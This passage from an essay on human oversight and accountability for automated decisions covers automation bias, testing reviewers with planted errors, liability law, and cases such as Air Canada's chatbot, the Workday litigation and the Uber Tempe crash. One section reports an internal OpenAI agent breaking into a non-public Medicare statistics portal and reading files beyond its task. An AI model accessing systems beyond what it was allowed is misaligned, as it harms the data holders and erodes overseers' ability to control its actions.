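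A system can also influence reviewers who don't accept its output. In simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, and people do not notice this shift. A judge who rejects a score may therefore still have thought mostly about danger and less about other considerations, such as the defendant's children.

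Reviewers can also lose vigilance, even when they have no particular faith in the system. An officer who reads 30 files a day from a system that errs in 2 percent of cases encounters an error about every second day. If the system errs only once in a thousand cases, the officer encounters one roughly every seven weeks. The EDPS warns that attention declines when failures are this rare. The participants who sorted galaxies reacted in the opposite way, so the effect of rarity may depend on what reviewers expect to see.

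Skill can fade as well. In one study reported by Sánchez, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent after they had got used to working with it. The study compared two periods, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed in between. If the loss is real, an organisation may not notice it until the AI fails, because doctors will still perform well with the AI's help.

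Time pressure makes automation bias worse because checking the software's output takes longer than agreeing with it. Software meant to help can add to that pressure. In the eye-tracking study, readers took 34 seconds on images with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds on images with none, a difference of 15 minutes over 100 such images.

Finally, a reviewer may spot the error and leave it alone. According to the EDPS, the managers in Poland's employment offices who discouraged or banned overrides feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Even without a ban, an adviser had reason to be cautious, because changing a correct category would be her mistake alone, while accepting a wrong one was a mistake she shared with the software and probably with her colleagues. Requiring a written justification for overrides, as in Allegheny County, adds to this imbalance unless reviewers sometimes have to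 justify agreement too.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to sort these failures. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a person can do this only under four conditions.

The person needs causal power, meaning the ability to change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option". They need epistemic access, which is "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. They need self-control, which is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through. And they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk.

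The EDPS adopts these conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as the ability to override the system when appropriate. This overlaps with causal power and omits the ability to keep paying attention, which Sterz and colleagues include in self-control. Their example is a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Even with complete authority over the vehicles, that person may be useless as a safeguard.

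In the Polish offices that banned overrides, advisers had a pseudo-option. Elsewhere, advisers could override the system but lacked epistemic access, because they were untrained and the system presented its results in a way that was hard to assess. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals could choose freely and knew about the bias, but their pay gave them no reason to correct it.

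The radiologists' errors are harder to explain with the four conditions. The radiologists had the power to disagree, had the images, and presumably intended to get the answer right. Counting their failure to recognize wrong suggestions as a lack of epistemic access would make that condition uninformative, because any reviewer who missed an error would then lack "sufficient" knowledge. The four conditions are useful for identifying what is missing from an oversight job, but they can't be used to predict how many errors a well-equipped reviewer will catch, which can only be measured with a test.

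### What an override rate can't show

Organisations often use an easier measure, the share of outputs that reviewers override. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was.

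Suppose three offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no outputs and override 50 of them, so all three have a 95 percent agreement rate.

| Office | Wrong outputs from the system | Overrides that corrected a wrong output | Overrides that spoiled a right output | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 50 | 70 |

Office A has excellent reviewers. Office B has a bad system and reviewers who catch a quarter of its errors. Office C has a good system and would make fewer mistakes without its reviewers. In a Polish office that prohibited overrides, the override rate would reflect only the advisers' compliance with the prohibition, not the quality of the system or of their judgement.

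A high override rate proves little either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment went against the model's advice very often, yet the model's bias still affected their choices. Green criticises official guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of a solely automated decision, because people who feel they ought to disagree more will often do so in the wrong cases. A target of 50 overrides per reviewer might turn Office A into Office C whenever the system improved.

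Distinguishing between the offices requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and with VioGén this may be impossible. If an officer raises a woman's risk rating, the police protect her and no attack follows, the override may have been unnecessary or it may have saved her life.

Fairness adds another difficulty because people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an employer's overseer must accept the hiring software company's interpretation of fairness. If not, a decision that looks like automation bias to the employer may look correct to the software company. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that the bias occurred.

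### Planted errors and unaided decisions

Where the right answer is clear, an organisation can plant wrong outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. The EDPS checklist of 2026 recommends doing this regularly and recording accuracy and speed, as long as this does not harm the reviewers' performance or the people whose cases they handle. Airport security has a similar practice called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught each one.

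Planted errors would quickly distinguish the three offices above if the reviewers treated them like real errors. Office A should catch all of them, Office B about a quarter and Office C none. Measuring one reviewer's detection rate precisely takes longer. If the bank plants one wrong refusal a day and the officer catches 14 of the first 20, his true rate could be from about 46 to 88 percent. If he catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 percent, but planting that many errors takes five months.

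Planting errors also changes how officers perform. An officer who used to meet an error every seven weeks now meets one every day, which probably makes him more alert. That is a benefit as long as the planting continues, but it means his results overstate how well he would do without it. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because if the bank plants only mismatched addresses, officers will get good at finding those.

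The EDPS explains why projected threats should keep screeners attentive but gives no figures for how many more real weapons screeners find as a result. Planting errors is well suited to measuring detection, but the claim that it also reduces inattention is based here more on reasoning than on results.

The checklist also advises testing reviewers periodically without the system. The colonoscopy study shows why this is useful for measuring skill, since the drop from 28.4 to 22.4 percent appeared only in examinations without AI. The checklist offers no evidence on whether occasional unaided work also preserves skill. An officer who decides two files a month without the system may not get enough practice.

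### Which other remedies have evidence behind them

Reviewers can also record their own opinion before they see the output. Green cites experiments, including his own with Chen, in which prompting people in this way improved their results when they worked with algorithms. This works against automation bias because the reviewer has to look at the evidence first. The organisation also gets a record of how often the output changed the reviewer's mind, which an override rate can't show. However, each file then takes about as long as it would without the system.

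The evidence for training is mixed. The EDPS cites research on industrial process control in which people who saw the system fail during training were less prone to automation bias afterwards. That makes system failures a better subject for training than general warnings. But Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors trained in AI still made mistakes when a language model gave them bad advice. So training doesn't remove the problem, though it may reduce it.

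Of the remedies, explanations have the most contradictory results. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate. A plausible reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from a right answer. Both results make sense if an explanation helps only when checking it is easier than doing the task from scratch. The courier's officer would have needed an explanation that led him to the missed payments and the address attached to them, because a list of factors such as "poor repayment history" would only have restated the error.

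According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch, the lead author of the mammography study, suggests showing users how probable each output is and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The 2026 checklist also calls for systems to display confidence scores. Sterz and colleagues say the benefits of training and confidence scores are inconsistent. They report better results for a method in which the system proposes a short list of answers that contains the right one with a known minimum probability. If the list has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the list. This method has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

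Adding a second reviewer may help less than it seems to. If each reader finds 39 percent of the cancers that an AI misses, and the two work independently, together they should find about 63 percent. But if both see the same misleading output and look less carefully at the same images, the second reader may add almost nothing. The EDPS says that reviewers who judge in parallel, without seeing each other's decisions, avoid the influence of the first opinion. At least one of them would also have to decide before seeing the system's output to avoid the system's influence.

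The checklist's recommendations on working conditions are its least tested. They include a maximum workload for each shift, rotation between tasks, and breaks after demanding decisions. Neither of the supervisor's documents reports an experiment on how much any of these measures improves error detection. A workload of 300 files a day is clearly too high, but an experiment could help an organisation set the limit, for example by testing whether reviewers catch more errors with 30 files a day than with 40.

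The checklist addresses reviewers' fear by calling on organisations to let them halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. A written promise may not persuade an adviser whose manager has always discouraged overrides. The organisation could make the promise more credible by checking what happened to people who halted the system, particularly those whose suspicions turned out to be wrong.

None of these measures can make up for a bad system. Even if the reviewers in Office B learnt to catch three quarters of the errors, 50 in every thousand decisions would still be wrong. The EDPS says in its checklist that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into production until its developers have fixed it. Green agrees and adds that the agency should stop using a system its developers can't fix.

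## Who answers, to whom and with what consequences

The reviewers in Office B leave 150 of every thousand decisions wrong, and somebody has to explain those decisions to the people they affect. Settling who that is in advance is much easier, because once something has gone wrong, everybody involved has a reason to name somebody else. The law mostly does this by attaching the duty to a role, so whoever holds the role has to answer even if they never saw the case.

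### Roles that carry the duty

Under the GDPR, the data controller has this role. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It must comply with the law and be able to show that it complies, so it can't use a lack of evidence as a defence. A processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions, has fewer duties. The courier's bank and the credit agency are each controllers for their own use of her data, and a cloud company that runs the model for the bank is a processor. If the company that wrote the model never handles applicants' data, it is neither, and the GDPR gives the courier no claim against it.

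The AI Act does cover that company, as the provider of a high-risk system. The provider answers to the authorities for the design, and the bank, as deployer, answers for the use. A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a tool meant for something harmless to a high-risk use. A bank that bought software for sorting emails and used it to rank loan applicants would have to answer for the design too. Most of these duties have been postponed to December 2027. Even then, the courier could complain to the authority but could not claim compensation under the Act.

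In government, the person who answers for a decision has often never heard of the case. Under a principle from the 1943 case *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*, British law treats a civil servant's decision as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. The principle assumes that an official made the decision. Australian social security law treats a computer program's decision as the decision of the head of the department.

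Without a rule of that kind, a court may find that nobody made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had received a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement of his debt, including interest. An official had entered some details into a template, and a computer had produced the letter. The taxpayer lost because two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision to waive the interest, since no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The reasoning is fairly orthodox, but it lets an agency disown a letter it sent by showing that no human thought about it.

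### A named senior manager

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it very hard to penalise individual bankers, because committees had taken the important decisions and no one person had been in charge. The Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most UK financial firms, is meant to prevent this.

A firm needs a regulator's approval before it can appoint someone to one of its most senior posts. It sends a statement of responsibilities with the application, setting out the parts of the business the person will manage, and must send a new version if those responsibilities change significantly. Banks also keep a map that shows how all the statements fit together. A credit model could easily be left out of the statements for both the head of lending and the head of operations, because the first might regard it as technology and the second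 as lending. The bank has to decide in writing who is responsible for the model before anything goes wrong.

Under the duty of responsibility, the regulator can penalise the senior manager who holds the statement only if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament first intended to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but in 2016, before that rule took effect, it moved the burden of proof to the regulators.

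Suppose the courier's bank were British and had broken a rule on treating customers fairly because one officer was confirming 300 refusals a day. The regulator would ask whether the head of lending knew about the 300, or would have known if she had asked for the figures. It would also ask whether she had the reviewers tested with planted errors, and what she did with the results. It would count in her favour if she had asked the board for more staff and been refused, but probably not if she had delegated the matter to a competent deputy and never checked again. The penalties range from public censure and a fine to a ban from working in financial services.

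The regulators have penalised few senior managers so far, but one case concerned bought-in technology. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a company in its parent group. The platform failed, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the UK's two main financial regulators, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check the supplier's assurances that it was ready. The conduct rule he broke uses the same reasonable-steps test. The case did not involve automated decisions about people, but the reasoning would also apply to a head of lending who accepted a vendor's word that its credit model was accurate.

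The duty applies all year and covers whatever the manager ought to have found out, so it is broader than the annual certificate that US trading rules require of a broker's chief executive. But a senior manager answers to the regulator, so the courier could not use the regime to make the head of lending explain anything to her.

### Forums and their powers

She has to take her complaint to a forum, and forums differ greatly in what they can do. The table gives the usual position in Britain and the EU.

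| Forum | Who can start proceedings | What it can demand to see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The person affected | The organisation's own file | A new decision |
| Ombudsman | The person affected, usually after complaining to the organisation | Documents and explanations from the organisation | Compensation or correction in some schemes, only recommendations in others |
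| Regulator | A person who complains, or the regulator itself | Documents, data, and access to premises and equipment | Changes, a ban on the processing, a fine, but rarely compensation |
| Court | A person or organisation with a legal claim | Evidence relevant to the claim, including the other side's | Compensation, or that a public body take the decision again |
| Public auditor | The auditor | The records of the bodies it audits | Nothing, but it reports to parliament |
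| Parliament | A committee of its members | Witnesses and papers, if they are within its reach | Nothing in a single case, but parliament can change the law |

A body that can demand evidence cannot always order a remedy. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, can compel witnesses and documents much as the High Court can, but can only recommend a remedy. The Financial Ombudsman Service can order a bank to pay, and the decision is binding on the bank if the customer accepts it.

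The person affected also has the least control over the forums best placed to find a system-wide fault. An ombudsman who looks at one refusal sees one merged file. A public auditor can sample a thousand decisions and find the 150 that are wrong, but no claimant can make the auditor begin, and the auditor can't correct any of the 150. A data protection regulator comes closest to dealing with both the single case and the whole system. It can start an investigation from one complaint, ask for the figures on everybody else, forbid the processing, and fine the controller up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A claimant who wants compensation will still usually have to go to court.

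### The airline and its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the site, which said that the airline did not give the reduction after the journey. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

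*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) came before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees.

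Moffatt did not have to find out who built the chatbot or how it worked. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about either, and still lost. This suits a customer who has a screenshot and a small claim. But the airline paid without anyone explaining why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. The tribunal's decision also does not bind other courts, though its reasoning is hard to fault.

US bank regulators have taken the same position on suppliers. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued joint guidance stating that using a third party does not diminish or remove a bank's responsibility to operate safely and comply with the law, including consumer protection law. A bank therefore can't excuse a refusal by blaming a vendor's model. The guidance is not binding, but the laws it refers to are, and a federal statute lets the regulators examine many of the services that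 vendors perform for banks. Small banks may find it hard to meet this responsibility, because a large vendor has little reason to show them how its model works. The regulators expect them to consider that before they sign a contract.

### Workday as the employers' agent

Moffatt could hold the airline responsible because he knew whose chatbot had misled him. A job applicant rejected by a hundred employers may suspect that the same software was behind many of the refusals, but suing the employers one at a time would not test that. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, instead sued the software company Workday. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

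US discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, held that Workday was not an employment agency but that Mobley could proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent. He alleged that employers had delegated to Workday's software the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. The judge assumed this was true because she was deciding whether the claim could go ahead. A company that merely supplied a spreadsheet would not be an agent, because the employer would still do the sorting.

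In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a "collective". Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that on 22 June 2026 she also let claims under California's own discrimination law proceed, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anybody, or that Workday was in fact an agent.

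Workday argues that it is a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It told the technology site ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court filings, two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Whether Workday acted as an agent would therefore have to be judged job by job. The company adds that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them.

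It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will report rejections from both groups of employers. A useful comparison would need the rate at which similar applicants advanced in each group.

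The argument about judging each job separately is more serious. If the judge accepts it, Workday might still be liable as an agent in principle, but few applicants would try to prove it, because each would have to do so alone and only the employer and Workday know the software's settings.

If Mobley wins, another party would be answerable alongside the employers. A Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

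### Defective software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also lets an injured person claim compensation directly from the company that made the software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and, unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

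Suppose a man with diabetes uses an app that calculates his insulin, and one day it recommends ten times his usual dose. He ends up in hospital. Because he can't inspect the software, he would normally have little hope of proving it was defective.

Under the directive, if he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the app was defective. It must also presume this if he shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

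Another presumption applies when the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence but the technology is so complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving the case. The claimant then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, so a presumption changes who loses if the evidence remains unclear.

Once the postponed duties apply, a manufacturer's breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could also help an injured claimant. For instance, a medical system with no working override might be presumed defective if a patient is harmed because staff could not stop it.

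The directive does not help the courier, because it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. It excludes purely financial harm, such as income lost because a loan was refused, and discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. Most automated decisions about credit, jobs and benefits therefore fall outside it.

The European Commission had proposed a second law for the rest, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, which would have applied to fault-based claims, including those about discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. With that presumption, the courier would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but not how the fault led to the output. In February 2025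 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National law now governs such claims, except those brought under EU laws such as the GDPR.

### OpenAI before the Australian parliament

Courts usually obtain an explanation and impose a consequence in the same proceedings, but an Australian inquiry in October 2026 only obtained an explanation. It concerned an internal OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending. In June, the agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. It had made no decision about anybody, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

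Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government papers to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, through an email address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff read the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the message.

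On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the parliament's joint committee on AI and began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the matter as technical. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI had since changed its practice and reported another break-in to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

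This meets most of Bovens' conditions for an accountability relationship. OpenAI explained itself, the committee questioned it, and the chair passed judgement. But the committee had no power to fine the company. Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news digest compiled partly by AI. The criminal law may not have fitted the case anyway. Offences that require intent are hard to apply to an AI agent, as a lawyer explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

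Even getting an account depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company had no specific duty to report the break-in. Both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A separate Senate inquiry had invited the two companies' chief executives for 1 October, but neither attended, citing the short notice. The Russian technology site iXBT notes in *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026) that the Senate can't compel witnesses who are outside Australia. It has much more power over its own government. In November, at a senator's request, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which revealed the nine days.

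The hearing still gave Australians an explanation, an apology and a public commitment that a later committee can cite against the company. The government also acted in November, though for future cases, by accepting 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies and announcing a regulator that could penalise AI companies, including for failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one of the options, an offence for a company that develops a model which causes harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This would apply much the same test to a company as the Senior Managers regime applies to a person. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the recommendations are only for the government to *consider* criminal offences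 and mandatory reporting. Legislation is not due until 2027.

### Many hands

OpenAI did not dispute whose agent it was, but the courier's refusal had more contributors: the credit agency, the manager who set the daily target, the officer, the software company whose model did not compare addresses, and the bank that bought the model without asking whether it did. Each can truthfully point to another. The agency expects banks to check, the software company expects its customers to configure the product, and the officer had only a minute and a half to review the case.

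In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to find one who contributed enough, or knew enough, to be held responsible for all of it. Dividing the responsibility exactly would be fairest, but someone has to investigate each person's part first, and the courier can't do that from outside.

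Under joint liability, a person harmed by an automated decision can claim her full loss from any one of the liable parties, without first working out each party's share of the fault. Suppose she lost 3,000 euros, and a court would put 50 percent of the fault on an agency, 30 percent on a bank and 20 percent on a software company. If each owes only its own share, she has to pursue all three, and if the agency is bankrupt, she does not recover its 1,500 euros. If they are jointly liable, she can collect the full 3,000 from the bank, which then has to recover what it can from the others. The GDPR makes controllers and processors involved in the same processing jointly liable, except for any that proves it was not in any way responsible. The Product Liability Directive has a similar rule for companies that are liable for the same damage.

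This seems to me the right way round for the claimant, because the bank chose its suppliers and she did not.

Under joint liability, a bank that was only slightly at fault can end up paying an insolvent agency's share. A large vendor may also be able to shift its loss to its smaller customers by contract. Joint liability applies only to companies that are themselves liable, so under the GDPR, a software company that never handled her data would not be liable in this example.

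Its main weakness is that it establishes who must pay compensation but not who must explain the decision. The bank could pay the courier 3,000 euros within a week and still leave the error in her file.

If a bank names its head of lending as the single owner who must explain every refusal, whoever contributed to it, she can't simply blame the agency. She also has a reason to act beforehand, for example by insisting on a contract that gives the bank access to the vendor's test results. Abarca's fine shows that a regulator can hold a manager to account for failing to question a supplier, even though the failure was in the supplier's platform.

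Naming an owner works badly if the owner has no power over the system. A bank could name a middle manager who cannot change the model or hire reviewers, and whose main role would be to be dismissed if something went wrong. The Senior Managers regime reduces this risk by requiring approval and limiting the role to people who run part of the firm. The regime can still end with nobody penalised, because a firm can break a rule even when every manager has taken reasonable steps. That is defensible for the managers, provided that the firm still has to explain the outcome and pay for it.

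The two answers therefore work best together, making the bank liable to the courier for the whole loss and requiring a named manager there to find out what happened. Neither helps much when the evidence belongs to another company. SCHUFA refused to give OQ its weights because it considered them trade secrets, and it might well have refused a head of lending for the same reason.

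## Whether the reviewer should bear the blame

A bank that wants to avoid both the compensation and the inquiry could simply blame the credit officer. His name is in the decision record, and the refusal could not have gone out without his click. The argument against him goes like this:

1. He had the last chance to prevent the harm.
2. He had the power to prevent it.
3. Whoever has the last chance and the power to prevent a harm is responsible for it.
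4. So the wrongful refusal is his.

The first premise is true of the courier's officer, but being last means little by itself. Suppose the bank had put an automatic address check after his review, and the check had failed too. He would no longer have been last, although he would have done the same thing with the same file. When the bank designs the process, it decides who comes last and how long the last reviewer has, which for this officer was 96 seconds.

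The second premise wrongly assumes that having a button to correct refusals meant the officer was able to use it well. He could correct any one of the 300 refusals but did not have time to check them all. Ignorance does not fully excuse him, because both addresses were on his screen. With twenty minutes and some training on merged files, he would have had very little excuse.

The third premise is the weakest. It doesn't mention knowledge, and even if it did, the officer would be only one of the people responsible. The manager who set the daily target could also have prevented the refusal, earlier and for all 300 applicants at once. The officer is solely responsible only if a later chance to prevent the refusal cancels the earlier ones. Courts in the English-speaking world once applied a rule of this kind, called last clear chance, which let a careless claimant recover full damages from a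 defendant who had the final opportunity to avoid the accident. Most American states have since replaced it with rules that divide the loss according to fault.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to shield the driver from the full force, except that here the human protects the technology's reputation.

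One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which gave a misleading reading. The accident had begun with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks while managers kept the reactor running.

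Her other main example is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover control. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish also points out that American regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and that they don't certify how the two work together. By that standard, if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A bank does much the same if it tests its model's accuracy but never tests the model and the officer together.

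Operators do not always take the blame for an accident. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong, and investigators had been looking for the cause for months before the story became public. Elish expects a crumple zone to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident, when the operator is in public view and nobody yet understands the fault.

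She is writing about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. A few well-chosen accidents can't show how common the pattern is. An experiment published in 2020 by Edmond Awad and colleagues supports a narrower version of her claim. They asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more, but when both did, people blamed the machine less.

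### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Both the system and its human operator made errors. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat, employed to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the classification changed, it ignored where she had been before. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left,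 the system determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, to guard against false alarms and to let the operator take control.

Vasquez was looking down until about one second before the impact. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash, and they concluded that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause.

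The first two premises therefore fit Vasquez much better than they fit the credit officer. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear view and probably enough time, and she knew what her job was. Elish discussed the case before this final report came out, and the report makes Vasquez a less convincing example of someone with little control.

But the third premise fails here too, because Uber had several earlier chances to prevent the crash. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, to avoid possible radar interference, without fully replacing them. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed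 nine and retrained nine, so it knew that operators were getting distracted. The NTSB says that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing to the crash. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The legal consequences were uneven. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which adds that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez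 had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a different phone and that Uber shared the blame for leaving her alone in the car. Because she pleaded guilty, neither claim was tested at trial.

Chiodo and colleagues present the Uber test driver as a scapegoat. They overstate their case when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable "in any way or form". Uber settled with the victim's family, Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and a federal agency investigated the company and published its failings. Chiodo and colleagues also make an exception for people who can be shown to have been seriously negligent, and watching television at the wheel would surely qualify. They are right, though, that only the employee faced criminal charges.

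The NTSB does not assign fault, so calling Vasquez's inattention the "probable cause" does not mean that she deserved most of the blame, although newspaper readers could easily take it that way. Blaming her also did little to protect other pedestrians. Long before she was convicted, Uber had put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift.

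### When nobody seems to be responsible

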